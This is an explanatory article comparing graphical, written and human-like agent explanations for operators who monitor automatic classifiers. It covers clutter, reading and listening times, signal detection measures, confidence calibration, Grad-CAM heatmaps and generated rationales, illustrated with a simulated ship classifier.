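# Graphical, written and human-like agent explanations for operators who monitor automatic classifiers

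## Classifiers, operators and three ways to explain a label

An autonomous classifier is a computer system that assigns labels to images, signals or tracks without waiting for a request about each one. Developers have built classifiers to find, for example, tumours in breast scans and weapons in luggage. Because classifiers make mistakes, a person called the operator often watches the output and can accept or overrule each label. This work is called a monitoring task, and operators often do it alongside other duties.

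The operator must decide which labels to accept. Designers try to help by adding an explanation to the display, which may show how likely the label is to be right or which part of the image led to it. They can draw the explanation, write it out, or have an artificial face or voice present it. The choice of format may affect how crowded the screen is, how fast the operator works, how well they understand the label, how much they trust the classifier, and whether they accept the right labels and reject the wrong ones. A format can do well on one outcome and badly on another, so each outcome needs its own definition.

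### One label in three forms

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a ship classifier built for a simulated submarine periscope. The classifier labels each ship a warship or a merchant ship, and the operator, who also sees the ship, accepts the label or enters another. Warships have gun turrets at the front and a radar tower in the middle, while merchant ships carry containers or cranes at the front and lifeboats at the back. Anyone with a few minutes' training can tell them apart in good weather, but it is much harder in fog.

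Suppose a ship appears in haze. The classifier labels it a warship with a probability of 80%, based mostly on a shape on the foredeck. A graphical explanation might show two bars, a long one for "warship" and a short one for "merchant ship". It might instead lay a heatmap over the picture. Software estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the label and colours the parts that contributed most, here the foredeck, brightest. A text explanation might read "Warship, 80% likely, because of the gun turret forward". A human-like agent would appear as a face beside the picture and speak that sentence, perhaps with a rising tone when the classifier's confidence is low.

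*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the methods that make a classifier's workings explicable, the explanation itself, and the interface that presents it. The distinction is useful because problems can arise at any of these levels. For example, an accurate explanation can be displayed unreadably, or a fluent sentence can misreport what the classifier computed. Moving between formats can also require interpretation. If a heatmap marks a patch of foredeck, a person or program has to recognise that patch as a gun turret before a sentence can name it.

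### Clutter, assessment time and interpretability

Clutter is display content whose amount or arrangement makes the needed item harder to find or read. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, list several ways to measure it. The simplest is to count the objects on the screen. Others use the density of edges, or the variation in colour, contrast and line orientation across the image. The list also includes overlay clutter, which is present whenever one image lies on top of another. These measures can give different results for the same explanation. A heatmap adds only one object, but it covers the ship the operator needs to inspect. A sentence below the picture leaves the ship uncovered but adds a line of small print.

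Whether an item is clutter also depends on the operator's task. The bar for "merchant ship" is clutter when the operator needs only the top label, but it helps when they are deciding whether to take a second look.

Assessment time is the time an operator takes to judge one label. A shorter time is better only if the judgements stay as good, because an operator can also save time by not looking at the ships. Researchers often measure workload as well, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the US space agency. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) describes how it works. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original version, they also compare the scales in pairs and pick the one in each pair that matters more to their idea of workload, and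 these choices are used to weight the ratings. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings.

Workload ratings cannot replace measurements of time and errors. Hart warns that the ratings may or may not change with performance, and that a dull monitoring task can feel very demanding. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues had 74 people judge labels for everyday photographs. Participants spent 19.2 seconds per photograph when a bar graph showed the classifier's confidence and 16.4 seconds when the display omitted it, but their NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ. Either participants did not feel the extra time as a burden or the questionnaire was too coarse to detect it.

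Interpretability is how well an operator can tell from the display why the classifier gave its label. One way to test it is to ask the operator what the classifier relied on, or what label it would give the next ship. Asking whether the explanation felt clear does not test this, because an operator who sees a heatmap highlighting the foredeck may feel well informed without knowing whether the classifier responded to a turret, a crane or a patch of glare. If the heatmap lacks faithfulness, meaning that it does not accurately reflect what the classifier computed, it gives the operator a wrong explanation even if it seems clear.

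### Trust, acceptance and correct use

Researchers use "trust" for a feeling, an intention and a behaviour, which causes much confusion. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define it as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. They treat reliance as a behaviour, which trust "guides, but does not completely determine". An operator with a long queue of ships to check may accept labels from a classifier he distrusts. Another may trust the classifier in general and still reject the label "warship" for a vessel stacked with containers.

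After each photograph, Ingram and colleagues had participants rate their trust in the classifier on a slider from 0 to 100 and either keep or replace its label. When the photograph was clear and the label wrong, participants kept only 6.6% of the labels, yet their trust averaged 23.6. When the label on a clear photograph was right, they kept 86.9%, and trust averaged 72.1. Average ratings and percentages of decisions are on different scales, so the gaps between them mean little, but the ratings clearly changed less than the decisions did. This makes sense because participants were instructed to rate the classifier over the whole session, not the label in front of them.

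Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the classifier is to be right. Lee and See describe failures from both too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With the ship classifier, over-reliance means accepting wrong labels, and the opposite failure is rejecting correct ones.

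A finding that an explanation increased trust is ambiguous. If trust rises equally for every label, the operator will reject fewer right labels but also accept more wrong ones. Calibration improves only if the explanation helps the operator tell right labels from wrong ones.

### Measuring correct use with d′

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory comes from research on perception, where a person has to pick out a faint signal from noise. For the ship operator, a hit is accepting a right label and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one. The hit rate is the share of right labels that the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong labels that the operator accepts. Then

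d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An operator who accepts right and wrong labels equally often has a d′ of zero, however many labels that is.

Suppose two operators each see the same 200 labels, of which 140 are right and 60 are wrong.

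| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, of 140 | 126 | 133 |
| Wrong labels accepted, of 60 | 18 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| z(hit rate) | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.52 | 0.00 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| Share of all labels accepted | 72% | 81.5% |

Operator B agrees with the classifier more often than operator A but is worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. Part of the difference is that B is more willing to accept labels. An operator with A's d′ who accepted 133 right labels, as B does, would also accept about 26 wrong ones, while B accepts 30.

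Signal detection theory measures that willingness separately, as the criterion c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. The lower c is, the less evidence the operator needs before accepting. It is −0.38 for A and −0.82 for B. An explanation can change c without changing d′. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But the groups that received a recommendation had a c 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people without AI help, so they needed less evidence to say the theme was there.

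Papers define hits differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts rejecting a flawed recommendation as a hit. Swapping the convention leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, so readers can compare d′ across such papers but should check the definitions before comparing c.

Carter and colleagues use d′ to measure calibrated trust, but d′ is a measure of behaviour, and a high value has more than one possible cause. On a clear day, an operator may score well by recognising the ships unaided and ignoring the classifier. To attribute a high score to an explanation, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same ships and labels without the explanation. Stated trust is a poor substitute for d′, because questionnaire trust and d′ correlated at only 0.36 across participants in the periscope study.

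d′ also does not determine which operator does the job better. Suppose the classifier improves until 95% of its labels are right, and both operators keep their hit and false-alarm rates. A now makes the correct decision on 89% of labels and B on about 93%, because B rarely rejects a right label and few labels are now wrong. But B still accepts half of the wrong ones. If mistaking a warship for a merchant ship is far worse than taking a needless second look, A is still the better operator. Reporting both rates together with d′ is therefore best.

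### When one format carries more information

Comparing a picture with a sentence is fair only if both carry the same content. Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, called two representations informationally equivalent if each allows a reader to construct the other without loss. Equivalent representations can still differ in how much work they take to use. Simon's example is a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, cut into two squares by one line and into two triangles by a diagonal. To show that the two lines cross, a reader could write a proof from a verbal description, solve a pair of equations, or look at a drawing. All three carry the same information, but most people find the drawing by far the easiest to use. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call representations "computationally equivalent" only if they also let a reader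 draw the same inferences with similar ease and speed.

With only two classes of ship, "warship, 80%" and a pair of bars with a marked scale are informationally equivalent, since the other class must be at 20%. If operators judge labels faster with the bars, the gain comes from the graphical format. With more classes, the two are no longer equivalent. "Frigate, 45%" could mean that "destroyer" follows at 40%, or that no other class exceeds 10%. An operator would want to look much harder at the ship in the first case, and only the bars show which case it is.

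Ingram and colleagues' displays differed in both format and the information they gave. The bar graph showed the classifier's five most probable labels, the percentage gave its confidence in one label, and the colour code reduced that confidence to low, medium or high. If the bar graph had led to better decisions, the comparison could not have shown whether the graphical format or the four extra labels were responsible. A designer who credited the format might replace a complete written list with bars and gain nothing.

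Human-like agents raise the same difficulty, because a voice that rises when the classifier is likely to be wrong carries information that a flat voice lacks. Carter and colleagues controlled for this with a group that heard the same rises and falls at random. A navy choosing between two finished displays can reasonably test them without such a control, provided that it does not take the result as proof that pictures work better than words.

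### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of perception and attention predict which display an operator should read faster, and why. They give little idea of how much faster, or of whether a faster reader will reject more wrong labels. Computational tests check an explanation against the classifier, without an operator. They can show that a heatmap has little to do with the label, but not whether anyone would understand it.

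Controlled experiments come closest to measuring correct use, because the researchers know which labels are right and can change the explanation while keeping the ships the same. But their settings differ from real monitoring work. Carter and colleagues tested undergraduates, Ingram and colleagues tested mostly university students, and the classifier was wrong half of the time in both experiments. An operator whose classifier errs once in a hundred labels has much less practice at catching errors and much more reason to stop checking. Simulated monitoring work adds some of the missing pressure by giving participants several duties at once, and it uses trained operators when researchers can recruit them. However, as a simulation becomes more realistic, it gets harder to tell whether the format of the explanation caused a result.

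Practitioners and users can report on months of real work, including explanations they have learned to ignore, but not on wrong labels they accepted and never found out about. Their preferences also need careful interpretation. Half of the participants in Ingram and colleagues' experiment named the bar graph as their favourite display, though it was the slowest of the four and did not significantly raise their trust.

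## What theories of perception and attention predict about clutter and speed

Before judging a label, an operator has to find the explanation, take it in and relate it to the ship. Research on vision, reading and listening gives approximate times for these steps, so a designer can compare the likely speed of graphics, text and a speaking agent before building any of them.

### How to measure clutter

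Counting items is a good way to measure clutter when the items are separate, like ship symbols on a chart, but it fails on a photograph of a harbour, where a crane could count as one item or twenty. Rosenholtz, Li and Nakano (2007), in *Measuring visual clutter*, tested three measures that a computer can calculate from any image.

Edge density is the number of edges, meaning places where brightness changes sharply, relative to the size of the image. Subband entropy treats clutter as the amount of visual information in the display. A program splits the image into layers, each holding detail of one size and orientation, and calculates the entropy of each layer:

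H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the layer that has a given value. A layer with the same value everywhere has an entropy of 0 bits. A layer whose values fall equally into four levels has 2 bits.

Feature congestion is a measure of clutter based on the idea that the more cluttered a display is, the harder it is to add a new item that would reliably draw attention. A program maps how much colour, contrast and orientation vary around each point, combines the maps and averages the result. If part of the screen already contains red, green, blue and yellow, a new marker in any of those colours will be easy to miss.

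All three measures correlated well with how people performed when searching complex images. But Rosenholtz and colleagues also found evidence that variation in colour adds to clutter, and only feature congestion takes colour into account. A heatmap that puts a smooth wash of red and yellow over a ship adds few sharp edges and may hide some, so it could lower edge density, but it should raise feature congestion. A caption in small black print adds many edges and no new colours. A designer who used edge density alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the heatmap was less cluttered than the caption.

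The background affects search time even when the items are easy to count. In *The Interaction of Clutter and Scene Size on Visual Search*, 49 people searched arrays of 18 letters laid over pictures of scenes. The number of letters stayed the same, but search times depended on how cluttered the scene was. A caption laid over an image of a busy harbour should therefore take longer to find than the same caption on a plain panel.

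No single measure covers everything people mean by clutter. Semizer, Gopu and Weiss (2026), in *Visual clutter*, varied the number of items in a scene, their arrangement and the complexity of the surface under them. All three factors contributed to clutter, but the computed measures and the human ratings each reflected only some of them. Semizer and colleagues recommend using both together.

### How search time grows with the number of items

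When the items are countable, search time usually follows a straight line:

time = a + b × N

N is the number of items on the display. The constant a is the time taken by steps that don't depend on N, such as pressing a key. The slope b is the time each additional item adds.

The slope, or the time each extra item adds to a search, varies widely with what the person is looking for. Wolfe (2020), in *Visual Search*, reports that people looking for a red square among green ones needed about 1 millisecond more for each extra square. People looking for a patch of plastic among patches of stone needed 35 milliseconds more per extra patch when the plastic was there and 81 when it was not. If a person must look directly at each item, the slope rises to between 250 and 333 milliseconds when the target is absent, because the eyes move to a new place only three or four times a second.

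Suppose a chart shows 40 ships, the operator wants to know whether any label is doubtful, and a is half a second.

| What the operator has to find | Slope b (ms per ship) | Time for 40 ships |
|---|---|---|
| A unique colour | about 1 | 0.5 s |
| A surface texture, when one ship has it | 35 | 1.9 s |
| A surface texture, when no ship has it | 81 | 3.7 s |
| A detail that requires a direct look at each ship, when no ship has it | 250–333 | 10.5–13.8 s |

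The plastic experiment used at most four patches, so the texture rows extrapolate far beyond its data. The slope is roughly twice as steep without a target because a person who checks items one by one finds a target after (N + 1)/2 items on average, but has to check all N when there is none. With 40 ships, that is an average of 20.5 checks with a target and 40 without.

A coloured marker on each doubtful label belongs in the first row of the table, while a small "55%" printed beside each ship belongs in the last row, because people can read small print only where they are looking. Each time an operator searches the chart and finds nothing, colour would therefore take about ten seconds or more less than the printed percentages. When a periscope shows a single ship, N is 1 and the saving is only about a third of a second.

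Colour can also narrow a search through text. Wolfe illustrates this with a display of 21 letters, seven of them green. Someone who knows the letter they want is green can ignore the other 14, which cuts the search slope to about a third. If amber marked eight doubtful ships out of 40, the operator could read only those eight written explanations.

These savings depend on a large difference between the target and everything else. People can tell an upright line from one tilted by 5 degrees when they look closely, but the upright line does not stand out among many tilted ones. It is also hard to find a target that lies between two kinds of distractor, such as an upright line among lines tilted 20 degrees to either side. On a chart that shows confidence as a gradual change from yellow to red, an operator should find the reddest ship easily but have trouble picking out the orange ones. *Visualization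 Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) lists thirteen principles of display design from the psychologist Christopher Wickens and coauthors, including the use of distinct steps of colour instead of gradual change.

Marking one part of an image draws attention away from the rest. *Visual Search* (Wolfe, 2025) describes how items with a unique colour, shape or size seem to grab attention whatever the person intends, and how people who have found one target tend to miss a second, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. If a classifier has mistaken glare on a ship's foredeck for a gun turret, a heatmap will draw the operator's attention to the foredeck and away from the lifeboats at the back of the ship, which would reveal the mistake.

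### Why a diagram can save work

Visual search research explains how people find an item. Larkin and Simon's argument about diagrams also covers what people do with several items once they have found them. They distinguish sentential representations, whose elements form a single sequence, as in a text, from diagrammatic ones, whose elements each have a location on a plane. A reader, or a computer program standing in for one, has to search for the relevant elements, recognise that they fit a rule and draw the inference.

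Larkin and Simon worked through a physics problem that asks for the ratio of two weights hanging at rest from ropes that run over three pulleys. The solution takes seven steps, and each step uses an earlier result and facts about which rope is attached to what. A program searching a list of sentences had to check elements 138 times, including 25 times for the first step alone. When the same facts were arranged by location, those needed for each step were at the current location or next to it, so almost no searching was needed.

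A second problem, from geometry, showed how a diagram makes recognition easier. The written version mentions two parallel lines and two lines that cross them, and the reader must prove something about triangles that the text does not describe. Readers have to construct these triangles and their angles from the text, but can see them in the drawing. The diagram did not make inference easier, since both versions needed four inferences.

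The figure of 138 comes from a model that assumes readers search a list sentence by sentence, applied to a problem with many connected facts. A classifier's explanation may contain one label and one reason, which leaves little to search for. The argument for graphics is stronger when the operator must compare five candidate labels, because the longest bar and the gap to the next one are visible at once. A heatmap saves the operator from working out which part of the ship "gun turret forward" refers to.

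Larkin and Simon add that a diagram helps only readers who know the procedures for using it. Physics students who have not learned to draw inferences from diagrams find them "largely useless", and a chess expert sees an open file, a clear column of squares, where a beginner sees separate empty squares. Similarly, an operator has to learn that a bright patch on a heatmap marks influence on the label. Someone who reads brightness as danger, or as the classifier's confidence, will quickly reach a wrong conclusion. A diagram can also fail to help because its designer has placed related items far apart, which is easy to do.

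Scaife and Rogers write in *External Cognition* that many researchers have reported that pictures help people understand texts and solve problems, but the mental processes behind the benefit remain unclear. Graphical displays vary so much that a result for pulley diagrams may not carry over to heatmaps.

### The time cost of words

The time needed to read or hear words is easier to estimate. An explanation might read, "Warship, 80 percent likely, because the shape on the foredeck resembles a gun turret, although haze hides the stern, where merchant ships would carry lifeboats." An operator reading 240 words a minute would finish these 25 words in about 6 seconds, and a voice speaking 150 words a minute would take 10 seconds.

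In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and people reading English as a second language are slower. The often-quoted figure of 300 is too high for the average reader.

For speech, 150 words a minute is a reasonable rate, but speaking rates vary. Brysbaert gives 140 to 180 words a minute for audiobooks, and Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner (2021), in *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*, give 120 to 180 for normal speaking. Conversation can be faster. Yuan, Liberman and Cieri (2006), in *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation*, give rates of 164, 193 and 236 words a minute for one collection of telephone calls. The lowest rate is each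 speaker's word count divided by the length of that speaker's turns, and the highest excludes silent pauses.

| | Words per minute | One 25-word explanation | 40 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, fast end of the usual range | 300 | 5.0 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Reading, average | 238 | 6.3 s | 4 min 12 s |
| Reading, slow end of the usual range | 175 | 8.6 s | 5 min 43 s |
| Listening, normal speech | 150 | 10.0 s | 6 min 40 s |
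| Listening, fast speech | 270 | 5.6 s | 3 min 42 s |

The last row is realistic for some listeners. In *A Lingering Question Addressed*, Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021) had the same people read and listen to matched texts. Participants read at an average of 269 words a minute and understood speech at 270 without loss, but comprehension dropped steeply at 315. Speech is therefore usually slower than reading because people talk slowly, and a synthetic voice could nearly match reading speed. Bragg and colleagues tested 1,409 volunteers and found that many could follow synthetic speech far faster than people normally talk. However, the test material was easy, consisting of single words, simple sentences and questions such as whether all animals speak fluent French. Brysbaert also describes an experiment in which comprehension of a formal lecture fell as soon as the recording was sped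 up. An operator hearing an unfamiliar reason while watching a ship may have similar difficulty with fast speech.

Readers can save time in ways that listeners cannot. The psychologist Ronald Carver estimated that people scan a text for a particular word at 650 words a minute, which would cut the time for 25 words to 2.3 seconds. Brysbaert doubts most of the distinctions Carver drew between reading speeds but accepts that scanning differs from ordinary reading. Operators who see the same sentence pattern all day will probably also learn where the informative words are. Listeners have little control over the pace and usually cannot go back to a phrase they missed.

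Length matters more than any of these differences. The nine-word version, "Warship, 80% likely, because of the gun turret forward", takes about 2 seconds to read and 4 to hear. Reading nine-word explanations for 40 ships would take 90 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for 25-word explanations. Reading 25-word explanations for only the eight amber-marked ships would take 50 seconds. Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust*, suggest that visual explanations are probably much more effective than verbal ones for a firefighter under extreme time pressure, but they did not test this. The reading times support their suggestion for 25-word explanations, but much less for a label and a two-word reason.

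### Speech, nearness and repetition

Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that people draw on partly separate mental resources for different kinds of task, including separate resources for seeing and hearing. Two tasks interfere more when they compete for the same resource. Adding up the seconds spent reading and listening doesn't account for this. Cha and colleagues list the design principle of dividing information between sight and hearing when a person must take it in at the same time.

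Speech can therefore save the ship operator time, even though listening to the explanation takes 10 seconds and reading it takes 6.3. Suppose the operator needs v seconds to inspect the ship. With text, the operator must read and inspect in turn, so the total is v + 6.3 seconds. With speech, if looking and listening overlap perfectly, the total is v or 10 seconds, whichever is longer. In haze, when inspection takes 8 seconds, the total is 14.3 seconds with text and 10 with speech. On a clear day, when inspection takes 2 seconds, the total is 8.3 seconds with text and still 10 with speech. The two formats take equally long when inspection takes 3.7 seconds.

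Perfect overlap is optimistic, since the operator has to think about both what the voice is describing and what is in view. The advantage also disappears if the operator already has to listen to a radio. Speech can also fall behind when ships arrive quickly. If 40 ships arrive in five minutes and the voice needs 10 seconds for each, it will have described only 30 by the time the last one appears. Another of Wickens's principles is that a display should spare people from having to remember important information. Text and graphics can stay on the screen while the operator checks the ship again, but the operator has to remember a spoken reason.

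The position of an explanation also affects how much effort it takes to use. Under the proximity compatibility principle, information that a person must combine for one task should be close together. Closeness can be physical, or it can come from a shared colour or a connecting line. An operator has to combine the reason for a label with the view of the ship, so a sentence at the edge of the screen is badly placed. Looking at the sentence and back at the ship takes two eye movements, or roughly half to two thirds of a second. Over 40 labels that adds 20 to 27 seconds, far less than reading the sentences takes.

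A heatmap is as close to the ship as an explanation can be, but it creates overlay clutter. An outline around the foredeck, or a thin line from the turret to a caption in the margin, would link the explanation to the ship without colouring over it. Letting operators hide the heatmap with a key would also help, but it would add an action for each label.

A designer who presents the same explanation in several formats avoids having to choose between them, and the repetition can help. In Wickens's example, a traffic light signals by both position and colour, so a driver who cannot distinguish the colours can use the position. Display designers call this redundancy gain. Research on learning has also found the opposite result, called the redundancy effect, in which people sometimes learn less when they receive the same content twice, for example as narration and identical on-screen text. They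 spend effort reading, listening and matching the two without gaining new information.

The difference is probably how much work it takes to absorb the second copy. A confidence bar that is both short and red takes no longer to read than one that is only short. When a 25-word sentence appears on the screen while a voice speaks it, the operator may try to read and listen at once, and most readers will finish before the voice does. Pairing a spoken reason with a silent outline around the turret avoids this duplication because each gives different information. Applying the redundancy effect to monitoring is an extrapolation, since a student tries to remember the material and an operator mostly needs it for a few seconds.

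### Whether a face draws attention away

A voice can be used without a face, and the theory of visual search gives some reason to worry that adding one would distract the operator. Colour, size and motion all guide attention, and an animated face in the corner of a monitoring screen may be the largest moving thing on it. If the operator glances at the face and back once for each label, 40 labels again take an extra 20 to 27 seconds. Glancing at the face also gives up the main advantage of speech, which is that the operator can keep looking at the ship.

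Direct evidence that faces distract people is harder to find in this research. Wolfe (2025) notes that observers looking for people in a street scene find them quickly, even when the figures have no unique colour or size, helped by knowing where people usually stand. An operator looking for gun turrets, by contrast, has no reason to search for a face. Researchers still disagree about when an object can capture attention against a person's intentions, so a small, still portrait could cause almost no distraction.

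Movement in an agent's face could be useful if it were rare. A face that moved only when the classifier was unsure of a label would act as an alarm, although a flashing border could do the same in less space. Any advantage specific to the face would have to come from people's social responses to it, which visual search theory does not cover.

### Predictions for the three formats

So far the theories mostly favour graphics, because most of the examples have concerned where something is or how large it is. Larkin and Simon point out that sentences can preserve other relations, such as logical sequence. This gives text an advantage in expressing exceptions ("looks like a turret, but survey ships carry similar domes"), causes ("confidence is low because haze hides the stern") and absences ("no containers or cranes on deck"). A heatmap can brighten the empty deck, but the operator must still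 guess whether the classifier responded to the deck itself or to the missing containers.

Designers can draw some of this content with arrows or crossed-out icons. Operators then have to learn the symbols, a condition Larkin and Simon attach to any diagram, and decoding several symbols together may take as long as reading a short sentence. The predictions below assume that operators know the graphical code and read the language fluently.

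| | Graphical explanation | Text explanation | Human-like agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Low for a bar or coloured marker, high for a heatmap over the ship | Leaves the ship clear, but fills the screen if every label has a sentence | None from the voice; the face adds a large item that may move |
| Speed in finding one doubtful label among many | Fastest, if a distinct colour marks it | Slow, because the operator must look at each label | Slow if the voice covers every label, fast if it announces only doubtful ones |
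| Speed in judging one label | Fast for simple comparisons | About 2 s for 9 words and 6 s for 25, added to the time spent on the ship | About 4 s for 9 words and 10 s for 25, partly while the operator inspects the ship |
| Interpretability: where the evidence is | Best | Weaker, because the operator must match words to parts of the ship | Same as text, but the operator must remember the words |
| Interpretability: exceptions, causes and negations | Weakest, unless the operator has learned special symbols | Best | Close to text for a short sentence, worse for a long one |

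## How each explanation is produced, and tests of whether it reflects the classifier

An explanation that is quick to understand is of little use to an operator if it is wrong about the classifier. The risk of error depends on how the software produces the explanation. A confidence figure comes from the same calculation that chose the label. A heatmap estimates which parts of the picture affected that calculation, and a written reason often comes from a separate step after the classifier has chosen the label.

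### From scores to a confidence figure

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each possible label. The scores can be any size, so the network turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(label) = exp(score of that label) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

Suppose a ship scores 3.8 for "warship" and 1.0 for "merchant ship". The exponentials of these scores are 44.7 and 2.7, so the probability of "warship" is 44.7 / 47.4, or 94%. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, and the confidence display shows that probability.

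Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but it does not make them match how often the classifier is right. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 80% of the labels given with 80% confidence are right. (Calibrated trust is a property of the operator.) Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a five-layer network of an older design with a newer 110-layer one. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

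Training is a likely cause of the network's overconfidence. It adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is −ln(p) for each image, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. Once the network labels almost every training image correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making it more confident. Raising p from 94% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.062 to 0.010 without changing any label. The network is then similarly confident on new images, although it gets more of their labels wrong. Guo and colleagues found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, but they do not claim to have proved the cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same overconfidence in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

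Researchers measure the problem by grouping labels with similar confidence into bands and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. If a classifier gives 100 ships a confidence of about 94% and labels 80 of them correctly, the gap is about 14 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bands, weighted by the number of labels in each. The 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.53% on a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

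Guo and colleagues reduced this to 1.26% with temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number T before the softmax. They chose the T that gave the lowest loss on images held back from training. With T = 2, the ship's scores become 1.9 and 0.5, and the probability of "warship" falls from 94% to 80%. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the label stays the same.

The correction works less well when conditions change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration error rose when images differed from the training data, even after temperature scaling. A T chosen using clear-day images may therefore leave the confidence shown to the operator too high in fog.

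A figure can also be well calibrated without being useful. A classifier that gave every ship 80% and was right about 80% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator could not use its figures to decide which ship to check first.

### How Grad-CAM draws a heatmap

Grad-CAM is a widely used way to draw heatmaps, introduced by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass many small filters over a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern appears. In the last such layer, the patterns tend to be parts of objects. To explain the label "warship", a program does the following:

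1. It takes the score for "warship", before softmax.
2. For every cell of every feature map, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over each map to get that map's weight.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell.
5. It replaces negative totals with zero and stretches the grid over the picture.

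In symbols, with A for a feature map, y for the score and Z for the number of cells:

weight of map k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A(k), summed over the cells

heatmap = max(0, Σ weight of map k × A(k)), summed over the maps

Suppose two feature maps are [4, 0; 2, 0] and [0, 4; 4, 0], with a semicolon between the top and bottom rows. If the gradients over the first map are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, its weight is their average, 0.5. Let the second map's weight be −0.25, so its pattern counts against "warship".

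| Cell | First map × 0.5 | Second map × −0.25 | Sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap is [2, 0; 0, 0], so only the top left cell is coloured. The bottom right cell is blank because it contains no evidence either way, the bottom left because its evidence for and against the label cancels out, and the top right because it contains only evidence against the label. If the top right cell shows lifeboats, the heatmap leaves out the best reason to doubt that the ship is a warship.

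Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those areas probably belong to other categories, and because keeping them sometimes made the map spread beyond the object. A designer could recover some of the lost evidence by drawing a second heatmap for "merchant ship", but this would add clutter.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is stretched to cover the picture. On a picture 1,400 pixels wide, each cell would be 100 pixels wide, so the smooth edges of the coloured patch come from the stretching, not from the classifier.

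Occlusion, a more direct method, covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the score drops. It is slower than Grad-CAM, which matters when ships arrive quickly, because the classifier has to run again for every patch, while Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

### How a model writes a reason

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in pictures and produces text. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built one for chest X-rays. Its first part turns the X-ray into a 7-by-7 grid of features, from which the classifier predicts a finding such as pneumonia. A text generator then uses the features and the predicted finding to write a reason. It learned from sentences in radiologists' reports that link a finding to its evidence in the scan.

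In this design, the label is fixed before the generator writes anything. The generator learned which evidence radiologists cite for a finding, and it has no step for rejecting the finding it receives. A ship system trained the same way would learn from many captions that pair "warship" with "gun turret forward". If the classifier mistook a crane in haze for a turret, the generator would probably still mention a turret, because the captions usually give that reason for the label.

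An explanation can describe the image accurately and still support the wrong label. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how factually correct the explanations were. In one case the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and the explanations misled clinicians in the experiment. A real shadow on an X-ray can have a different cause from the one the system suggests. A factually correct explanation may also be unfaithful, because it can describe a real shadow that had no effect on the classifier.

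The X-ray generator learned words such as "possible" and "clearly" from radiologists' reports, so they may reflect how doctors usually write about a finding rather than the classifier's confidence in the current one. A designer can avoid this by having a template insert the calibrated probability ("Warship, 80% likely") and letting the generator write only the words after "because".

### What an agent adds

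A human-like agent usually presents the same label, figure and reason as a text explanation. A speech synthesiser reads the text aloud, and animation software moves a face in time with the speech. The designer also chooses features that print lacks, such as voice, facial expression and tone. Each can stay fixed or vary with the classifier's confidence, as tone did in Carter and colleagues' periscope experiment.

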